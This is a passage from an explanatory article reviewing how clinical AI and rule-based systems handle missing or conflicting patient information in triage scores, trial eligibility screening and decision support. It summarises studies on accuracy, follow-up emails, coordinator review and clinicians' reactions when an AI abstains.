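The under-triage figures also depend on how unknowns are handled. Vera Zúñiga placed patients with unknowns in the highest category still possible, so an unknown almost never counts as under-triage. This leads to over-triage instead, which affected 9.6% to 12.9% of patients under the bounds policies when the clinician was unreliable. Vera Zúñiga calls this the safe direction, and it usually is, but it can mean tests or a hospital bed for someone who needs neither.

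### The Claude Opus 5.5 agent

With a reliable clinician and clean notes, the agent was as accurate as the bounds policy. It was far better at recognising missing information than the models in ClinDet-Bench, perhaps because it had a list of every input and could ask a question instead of having to answer at once.

On messy notes, with abbreviations, typing errors and text copied from earlier entries, the agent was more accurate than the bounds policy (99.8% against 98.6%, p = 0.047). But the agent used a much stronger model than Haiku, which read the notes for the bounds policy. When Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, replaced Haiku, the bounds policy reached 99.5% on the same notes. The agent's advantage therefore seems to come from reading the notes better than Haiku rather than from making better decisions than code. The study didn't test this directly by running the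 bounds policy with Opus 5.5 as the reader.

With the unreliable clinician, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, against 87.0% for the bounds policy (p < 0.001), and the agent reached a premature conclusion for 2.7% of patients, or about 32 of the 1,200. The argument for the divided system is that its code doesn't answer early or ask pointless questions, that anyone can inspect the code's logic, and that the system needs a model only for reading. Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim that it is more accurate than a capable agent.

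### The case reports in MedCalc-Bench

Real notes leave the category undetermined more often than the figures above suggest. Vera Zúñiga had Haiku read 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, then used code to check whether the documented facts determined the category.

| Score | Reports | Category determined | Matches the benchmark if missing = normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEART | 125 | 13% | 22% |
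| Wells | 125 | 19% | 81% |
| CURB-65 | 85 | 49% | 82% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 125 | 88% | 71% |
| PERC | 124 | 90% | 94% |
| All | 584 | 52% | 69% |

Only 52% of the reports contained enough information. PERC is easy to settle because one failed item is enough, whereas HEART has 11 inputs, some of which require a doctor's judgement. The share also depends on which model reads the reports, because a documented fact that the model misses counts as unknown. With Qwen, the share was 47%. In a separate set of 100 reports, it was 59%. Haiku found enough information for HEART in 12 of 20 reports in that set, so the 13% for HEART may not be typical.

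The last column is weaker evidence against the default than it looks. MedCalc-Bench's answers count unmentioned yes-or-no inputs as false, so a mismatch can't show that a patient had an undocumented condition. It more likely reflects different interpretations of the report. On HEART, only 73% of Haiku's inputs matched the benchmark's.

Some of the benchmark's answers are also wrong. An automated audit by Ye and colleagues flagged 279 of the original 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors. There can also be more than one reasonable way to code a rule. Vera Zúñiga's program reproduced only 51% of the benchmark's Cockcroft-Gault answers, even with the benchmark's own inputs, because the benchmark sometimes uses an ideal or adjusted weight instead of the patient's actual weight.

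### Translating a rule into logic

A programmer can code six risk scores by hand, but nobody will do the same for the rules of every clinical trial. A model therefore has to translate the rules into code as well, and it can get them wrong.

Erwin and colleagues' system splits government policies into yes-or-no questions and combines the answers with Kleene's tables. The hard part is writing the questions. When Llama 3 70B was given the questions and only had to join them with "and", "or" and "not", about 92% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the reference. When the models also had to write the questions, the better ones reached only 40% to 45%.

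The complete system chose the right kind of response (yes, no, irrelevant or a follow-up question) in 70.2% of test cases. The best competing system reached 77.9%, but it learned from thousands of examples, whereas this one used 20. Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 errors from the development data and traced 29% to the formula, 28% to matching the questions with the user's situation and 19% to the questions themselves.

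They considered 36% of the inspected cases debatable. For example, one policy gives a tax exemption for items sold to charity. The system asked whether the buyer was an eligible charity, and the benchmark counted that question as an error every time because its answers were based on the buyer being one.

Human programmers make mistakes too, and Krohn-Grimberghe found some in MedCalc-Bench's calculators. Code repeats an error for every patient until someone notices, but one correction then fixes it for all.

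Code can also choose the questions. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, had GPT-4o write a program for each of 82 public benefits in New York. Each program starts with no facts about the applicant and stops whenever it needs a missing one, which a language model then asks the applicant for. The F1 score, which reflects both missed and false positives, rose from 35.7 for GPT-4o alone to 55.6, with nearly the same number of questions. Models without such a program often signaled that they were ready to decide before they had asked for everything relevant.

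The program requests facts in the order its code uses them, so it can request an applicant's income even when their known age already rules out the benefit. The bounds policy avoids this by checking every possible outcome before each question.

### Solvers and unresolved facts

Several trial-matching systems pass the translated rule to a satisfiability solver, and how they use the solver matters when facts are missing. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts a patient as eligible if the solver finds no contradiction between the record and the criteria. A fact missing from the record can't contradict the criteria, so the metformin patient would pass. Such a system treats "possibly eligible" as "eligible" because it never checks whether the missing facts could make the patient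 ineligible.

Qu and colleagues instead have the model infer missing facts before the solver runs. If a note describes a man who walks independently and does his own shopping, the model infers that he isn't confined to bed. They tested three open models on trial-matching data from 2023 and averaged the results.

| Method | Accuracy | Eligible patients accepted | Ineligible patients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
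| Model alone | 58.0% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| Model and solver | 74.3% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Model, inference and solver | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the solver. Inference added less than half a percentage point on average across three years of data, and lowered accuracy on the 2021 set. It helped more when the researchers deliberately weakened the clues in cases that both solver versions had got right. Accuracy was then 98.0% with inference and 91.5% without it. Qu and colleagues warn that the model can infer too much.

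A solver doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a solver-based system called VERDICT reached an F1 of 0.83 on 363 patient-trial pairs with GPT-5-mini. A prompt without a solver reached 0.78, and another solver-based system reached 0.70. VERDICT records whether each fact came from the patient's record, from a policy on missing facts, or from neither. It answers only "eligible" or "ineligible" and assumes that unresolved facts favor the patient, but it lists those assumptions so that a clinician can check them.

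VERDICT still made 59 errors in that test, even though code made the decisions. In 31 of them, the system understood the criteria but filled in a missing fact differently from the benchmark, which had no written policy on missing facts. Only 10 came from mistranslating the text.

The same study measured how well language models follow a written policy on missing facts. When the prompt included the policy, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 reached the required decision in 65% to 68% of cases, no better overall than without it. Even with checked facts and the policy already applied to each criterion, they reached it in 71% to 81% of cases, while code given the same facts applies the policy every time.

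The reasons models give for a rejection are also a poor guide to what to ask, because a clinic could obtain the fact a model named and still get the same rejection. When the researchers edited patients' records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, the prompt-based systems changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases. Some of the edits were faulty (a clinician judged about 80% of a sample valid), but that can't account for most of the unchanged decisions.

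### A fourth value for conflicting records

A patient's record can contradict itself. If one hospital letter lists pancreatitis and another states "no history of pancreatitis", three-valued logic has no good label for whether the patient has had it. "Unknown" suggests that someone should look for more information, but they should find out which letter is wrong.

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, add a value for this. Their system, VerClin, checks which medical guidelines apply to a patient and labels each condition as entailed (true), contradicted (false), both or unknown. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves the other two alone. The remaining rules are:

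- "A and B" is false if either part is false. Otherwise it is both if either part is both, true if both parts are true, and unknown in all other cases.
- "A or B" is true if either part is true. Otherwise it is both if either part is both, false if both parts are false, and unknown in all other cases.

Code first evaluates every guideline. It then sends a language model only the unknown conditions that could still change whether a guideline applies, and recalculates with the model's answers. This uses the same idea as the bounds policy, but the questions go to a model that rereads the record instead of to a clinician.

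However, VerClin does not treat every gap as unknown. If a patient meets a guideline's conditions and an exclusion is undocumented, the guideline still applies. If the evidence about the exclusion conflicts, VerClin leaves the guideline unresolved. A record that doesn't mention pancreatitis would therefore not stop a recommendation, but two letters that disagree about whether the patient has had it would.

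Fan and colleagues scored the written medical advice that GPT-5.2 produced with VerClin's help.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | GPT-5.2 with five retrieved guidelines | VerClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 40.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.9 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| LLMEval-Med (reasoning and safety) | 85.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

On HealthBench Professional, the score fell from 74.2 to 65.6 when the team removed the step that sends unknown conditions to a model. The model's rereading evidently resolves many conditions that code can't match by itself. But the guidelines came from the benchmarks' own material, and the team corrected the system using its failures on the same benchmarks, so the scores probably overstate how well it works. The scores also measure the quality of advice, not eligibility decisions. And no code checks whether GPT-5.2's final text follows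 the guidelines.

### Genuine quotations that prove nothing

Code can't correct a fact that the model misread. Suppose a model labels past pancreatitis as absent and quotes "denies abdominal pain" as evidence. The quotation passes the check because the words are in the note, but they describe today's symptoms, not the patient's history. The code then treats pancreatitis as settled and never requests more information about it.

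A model can quote a source accurately even when the quotation doesn't fully support its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart and diabetes guidelines and back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%, as judged by another model. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the wording check.

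Most of Opus 5's quotations were too short and supported only part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better ones, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. A single fact such as a blood pressure is easier to support than a sentence of medical advice, so models should do better when extracting facts from patient notes. A second model could also check whether each quotation supports its label, as the judge did here, though it might make the same mistakes as the first.

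In Vera Zúñiga's simulation, Haiku labelled an undocumented finding as absent about 26 times in 1,200 cases. Qwen made a less harmful mistake, labelling 17% of documented denials as unknown, so the system asked about them if they mattered. That raised the number of questions from 0.92 to 1.23 per patient, but accuracy reached 99.8%.

Hospital notes will probably cause more false "absent" labels than these synthetic notes. If the model reading them is as sensitive to wording as the models Murin tested, the same patient could get a question under one prompt and a final answer under another.

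Asking the clinician to confirm doubtful facts catches some of the errors. At a confidence threshold of 90%, Haiku's extractions led to about 18 confirmations in 1,200 cases, and 9 of them uncovered an error. Raising the threshold to 99% caught 19 errors but took about 990 confirmations, because the model had been highly confident when it made the other ten errors.

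## What happens after the system says unknown?

In Vera Zúñiga's simulation, a program played the clinician and responded immediately to every question, even in the version where some of its answers were wrong or missing. In a hospital, an unknown becomes a message to a busy person, who may reply late or not at all. The case for returning unknown depends on getting that reply. In the earlier example of the cancer drug, forgetting roughly 8% of unknowns was enough to cancel the benefit.

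### TrialTriage's emails

Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, describes a system that sends the message itself. It screens patients for a hypothetical early-stage trial in pancreatic cancer with seven criteria, such as an age of 18 to 80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts the facts from a short description of the patient, and code labels the case eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. An ambiguous case then goes through these steps:

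1. The system emails the trial's investigator and lists the missing or unclear facts.
2. When a reply arrives, Claude judges whether it contains usable information. If it does, Claude extracts the new facts and the code classifies the case again.
3. If no reply arrives within 24 hours, the system sends a second email.
4. After another 24 hours, a third email tells the investigator that the case needs manual review, and the system stops working on it.

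TrialTriage classified all 90 of its synthetic test cases correctly, including the 30 ambiguous ones. This is weak evidence about real patients, because three language models wrote the cases from the same seven criteria that the code applies. Kern had also corrected the code during testing, because it accepted "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", which caused disagreements on more than half of the cases written by Grok 4.

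Kern ran a much smaller test of the email exchange, using six ambiguous cases and playing the investigator himself. He supplied the missing facts for four patients, and the code reclassified all four as eligible. For the other two, he replied that he didn't have the information, and they stayed ambiguous. He answered every email within 24 hours, so the test didn't cover the reminder or the 48-hour limit. The test shows that the system can process replies, but since Kern wrote them all, it doesn't show whether investigators would respond.

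The design of the last step is also weak, because the third email goes to the same investigator who ignored the first two. Kern plans to add a named second reviewer.

Even 48 hours can be too long. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a report on a randomised trial, points out that a cancer trial usually matters to a patient only when they need a new treatment, typically because the disease has progressed. Kern cites a study in which processing took 48 hours after a scan had shown progression. By the time the trial notification went out, 20% of the patients had started another treatment.

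Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of the same cases by hand, a rare measurement of how people handle missing facts. They got 48 of their 50 judgements about ambiguous cases right. One reviewer wrongly rejected a patient whose bilirubin result (a liver test) was missing, and another wrongly accepted a patient whose fitness score the description only implied. The reviewers did far better than most models did in ClinDet-Bench, but their case descriptions were two or three sentences long, and they had instructions to call any case with missing or vague data ambiguous.

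Taken literally, that instruction would make an 83-year-old with no bilirubin result count as ambiguous, although their age alone rules them out. A system that followed it would email investigators about missing facts that couldn't change the answer, and the investigators might then take the next email less seriously.

### Replies that don't settle the case

A prompt reply helps only if it contains a fact that matters. Yang and Wu tested this with Qwen 3.8 27B, which could request one hidden fact about a patient before naming a diagnosis or handing the case to a clinician. In 105 cases, they compared the fact Qwen chose with one picked at random.

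Qwen named a diagnosis in 71 cases after seeing the fact it had chosen, and in 60 after seeing a randomly chosen one. The difference could be due to chance, and choosing the fact did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. In the other 34 cases, Qwen still handed the patient to a clinician after seeing the fact it had chosen.

Qwen asked for another fact when it had already seen everything, and nobody in a clinic could answer such a request. Yang and Wu therefore separate unknowns that request a specific fact from unknowns that hand the whole case to a clinician. If a system merges the two, its users can't tell whether to find a test result or make the decision themselves.

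### Coordinators who check a "not eligible"

Research coordinators, who screen patients for trials, don't necessarily accept a firm answer either. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tool from the company Inato that 30 American research sites tried. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, used scanned records to judge each criterion as met, unmet or unknown. Site staff could then confirm or correct its labels. The study covered 485 patients and 36 trials.

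The tool agreed with the staff on 87% of 7,021 labels, but agreement depended on what the label meant for the patient.

| Tool's label | Effect on the patient | Labels that matched the staff's |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criterion met | Stays in | 100% |
| Exclusion criterion not met | Stays in | 100% |
| Inclusion criterion not met | Ruled out | 86% |
| Exclusion criterion met | Ruled out | 59% |

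More than 80% of the disagreements concerned labels that would have ruled a patient out. Callies and colleagues think that many coordinators were reluctant to exclude anyone without checking further. That would be sensible, because formal screening will probably catch a patient the tool wrongly keeps in, but nobody looks again at a patient it wrongly rules out.

The figures may exaggerate how often the tool was wrong. When staff had judged only the patient as a whole, the researchers inferred some of the labels from that judgement. A coordinator who marked a patient "to screen" may have wanted to check an exclusion criterion rather than declare it unmet. The perfect agreement on favourable labels may overstate the tool's accuracy, because staff may have simply accepted answers they welcomed.

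Callies and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows where to draw the line between "unmet" and "unknown", especially when records are incomplete, and that one threshold may not suit every user. They also tried to combine the labels into one decision per patient using the number or percentage of failed criteria, but no version was accurate enough.

This weakens one argument for three-valued software. The system at Rennes was useful because it ruled out many patients, whom the specialists could then skip. If coordinators check every "not eligible" anyway, each one takes them as much time as an "unknown". Showing which fact rules the patient out, with the passage from the record, might shorten the check.

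The tool saved reading time. Staff took about 9 minutes on average to review a patient for a trial, compared with 50 minutes for manual screening in an older study, and half of the reviews took 5.5 minutes or less. But these times don't include waiting for a missing test result or reaching a patient by phone. The staff's labels matched 97% of the tool's unknowns, which suggests that the facts were missing from the records, but doesn't show whether anyone later found them.

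### Partial matches at Cleveland Clinic

Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes a system that treats missing information as a reason for human review. The hospital group used Synapsis AI, a commercial product from Dyania Health, to screen patients for a trial in a rare heart disease. The system checked 1,476 records against 32 criteria and labelled each criterion "accept", "reject", "borderline" or "missing information".

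A patient who met every criterion was a complete match. A patient who was missing information for one or two criteria but met all the others was a partial match. A borderline match was a patient who was close to the limit on one or two criteria. An investigator reviewed all three groups.

Only 4 of the 46 matches were complete. Investigators judged 30 patients ready to recruit, including all 4 complete matches and 76.5% of the partial ones, which is consistent with 26 of 34 partial matches. If so, software that required a complete record would have found only 4 of the 30 patients, and investigators found the other 26 through the "missing information" label. Routine screening over the previous 90 days had found only one of the 30.

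Accepting every partial match without review would have let through about 8 patients who weren't ready to be recruited. Investigators rejected some matches because the model had made a mistake, and others for reasons outside the trial's written rules, such as advanced dementia. A review prompted by a missing fact can therefore catch unrelated problems.

The limit of two criteria with missing information is harder to defend. Investigators did not review patients who lacked information on three or more, so the system in effect rejected them. Yet three missing facts that one phone call could supply may matter less than one that requires a biopsy.

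Physicians checked 200 of the 1,446 rejections and agreed with 198, or 99%. If 1% of all the rejections were wrong, the system missed about 14 patients while it found 30. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

### An oncology platform with 3,804 patients

A larger evaluation followed 3,804 patients with advanced cancer for a year. Massive Bio (2026) makes the platform that was evaluated, and the study's lead author, Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla, co-founded the company. The platform uses language models to extract facts from patient records and a fixed set of coded rules and medical concepts to decide which trials fit.

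According to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), a commentary on the study, the platform flags incomplete data instead of inferring eligibility, and sends about 25% of cases to a human reviewer. If that share applies to patients, reviewers would have seen about 950 in the year, or 18 a week. Median screening time per patient fell from about 120 minutes to 30, including the clinician's check.

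Flagging did not prevent all the harm from missing data. Missing entries in the coded fields accounted for 28% of the platform's errors. Often the record implied that a patient met a criterion but nobody had documented it, and the platform missed the match, as it would have under the closed-world default.

Gaps in records also affect some groups more than others. The platform's overall accuracy score (F1) was about 7 points lower for Black patients than for white patients, mainly because of fragmented care histories and missing data, according to the study. CancerNetwork warns that flagging gaps instead of inferring the missing information may make such differences worse. A patient treated at four hospitals will get more unknowns than one treated at a single hospital, and will lose more trial places if nobody follows up on those unknowns. Inference has a similar problem, because it also needs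 evidence in the record.

### Missing-data instructions at Duke

The designers of a trial-matching system decide how it reports missing information, but doctors who write their own prompts decide this themselves. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users of Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals. Scout answers questions about one patient's record and cites its sources.

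In 12,164 tasks (15.1%), the prompt specified what to do about missing information. GPT-5.6 Luna classified the prompts, and the researchers did not measure its accuracy. Many of the other prompts didn't need such an instruction, since 40% of all tasks asked for a summary. But two example prompts that asked whether a patient qualified for a trial didn't mention missing facts either. Scout may handle gaps sensibly without being told, but the study did not test this.

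The instructions users did write vary in quality. One asked Scout to return "Unknown" if a value was unavailable, which keeps unknown distinct from true and false. Another asked for "N/A" in any field it couldn't fill, which a later reader could take to mean "not applicable". A third asked Scout to leave the field blank.

One user asked for a one-line history and told Scout to omit cancer and organ transplants if the patient had had neither. This keeps the history short and readable, but if it goes into the record, the next program will find no mention of cancer and can't tell whether the doctor ruled it out or never checked for it.

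### When the AI defers to the doctor

Simulations of systems that sometimes withhold an answer usually assume that the doctor then decides as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each treated nine patients in written cases based on real hospital records. All were short of breath, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three.

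The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every disease. For the second group, the researchers replaced all the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system, with the message "the model defers to you."

In cases where the AI's prediction was marked for withholding, clinicians working without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. Withholding them recovered only part of this loss and changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Clinicians who knew the AI had abstained failed to treat a disease more often than clinicians who worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. For these patients, too little treatment may do more harm than too much.

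Perhaps some clinicians applied the closed-world default themselves and took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was unlikely. Everyone in the second group had been warned against this before the six cases with AI, when they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

The experiment concerned predictions that were likely to be wrong, not facts missing from the record. A doctor who reads "no record of whether the patient has had pancreatitis" knows what to check, but "the model defers to you" doesn't explain the problem. The more specific message may work better, but the experiment did not compare the two. It showed that handing a case to a doctor can change the doctor's decision, so a hospital should test the wording on its own staff.

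These clinicians had to respond to every case, so the study can't show how often doctors ignore an "unknown" result. The closest evidence is the trial by Wright and colleagues. Most suggestions in that trial led to no change in the patient's list, but clinicians may have read some of them and disagreed rather than ignoring them.

### Fallbacks when no answer comes

A system that returns unknown needs a rule for what happens if the fact never arrives.

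| Fallback | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the higher risk | Vera Zúñiga's emergency scores | Patients who get tests or a bed they don't need |
| Refuse | Cleveland Clinic's limit of two missing criteria | Eligible patients who lose a place |
| Pass to a person | TrialTriage after 48 hours | Staff, and the patient if nobody acts |
| Keep the request open | An insurer that asks for more information | Patients who wait for treatment |

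When a risk score is uncertain, assuming the higher risk works because the categories have an order and overestimating is usually the safer mistake. Eligibility decisions often have no safer mistake. Refusing the drug to the metformin patient protects them if they have had pancreatitis, but otherwise leaves their diabetes untreated.

Refusing a patient whose eligibility is unknown is reasonable when a wrong approval could be fatal and the patient has other options. The refusal should still show that information is missing, so that the next doctor knows to ask for it.

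Passing the case to a person only postpones the problem unless someone else takes over when that person doesn't respond. Suppose an investigator answers 80% of requests. The 20% left unanswered is well above the 8% that cancelled the benefit in the cancer drug example. If a second person answers 80% of the requests passed on to them, 4% of the original requests remain unanswered. A reminder to the first person helps less, because someone on holiday will miss both emails.

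Software that can act on its own could also respond to an unknown by acting less independently. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) describe five levels of autonomy for clinical AI, from providing information to managing treatment. They propose that a system should withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions when the conditions that support them fail. For example, if a program normally ordered the diabetes drug itself, an unknown about pancreatitis could cause it to prepare the order and wait for a doctor's approval instead. Liu and Liu don't claim to have shown that their proposal is safe.

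Prior authorization has the clearest official alternative to approval or denial, which is the insurer's request for more information. The doctor's office has a reason to answer, because the insurer won't agree to pay until the office does. A trial investigator loses much less by ignoring an email about a possible patient.

But the patient may have to wait for treatment while the request is open. The insurer pays nothing in the meantime, so it has little financial reason to ask for less information. The US requirement to give this response through a standard interface starts in 2027, so it is too early to know how many incomplete requests will then end in approval, or how many the doctor's office will abandon.

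### Effects on patients

None of these studies shows that patients do better when software returns unknown. Kern used invented patients, Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, and Callies and colleagues measured accuracy and reviewing time. Cleveland Clinic counted patients who were ready to be recruited, not how they fared. The study of 3,804 patients measured matches, not enrolment, and the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* did not evaluate patient benefit.

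Better matching doesn't guarantee higher enrolment. Kern cites a randomised trial with 20,707 patients in which an accurate model had no effect on enrolment. He attributes this largely to missing clinical factors that the trials required, which led to the rejection of 23.2% of notifications. That can't be the whole explanation, because more than three quarters of the notifications were not rejected for this reason.

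A useful trial would randomly assign clinics to software that returns unknown or to software with a well-chosen default, and give both groups the same staff for follow-up. It would record how many unknowns the clinics resolved before the treatment decision, how long each took, and what happened to patients whose unknowns remained unresolved. For a drug, it would also count the patients harmed by taking it and those harmed by going without it.
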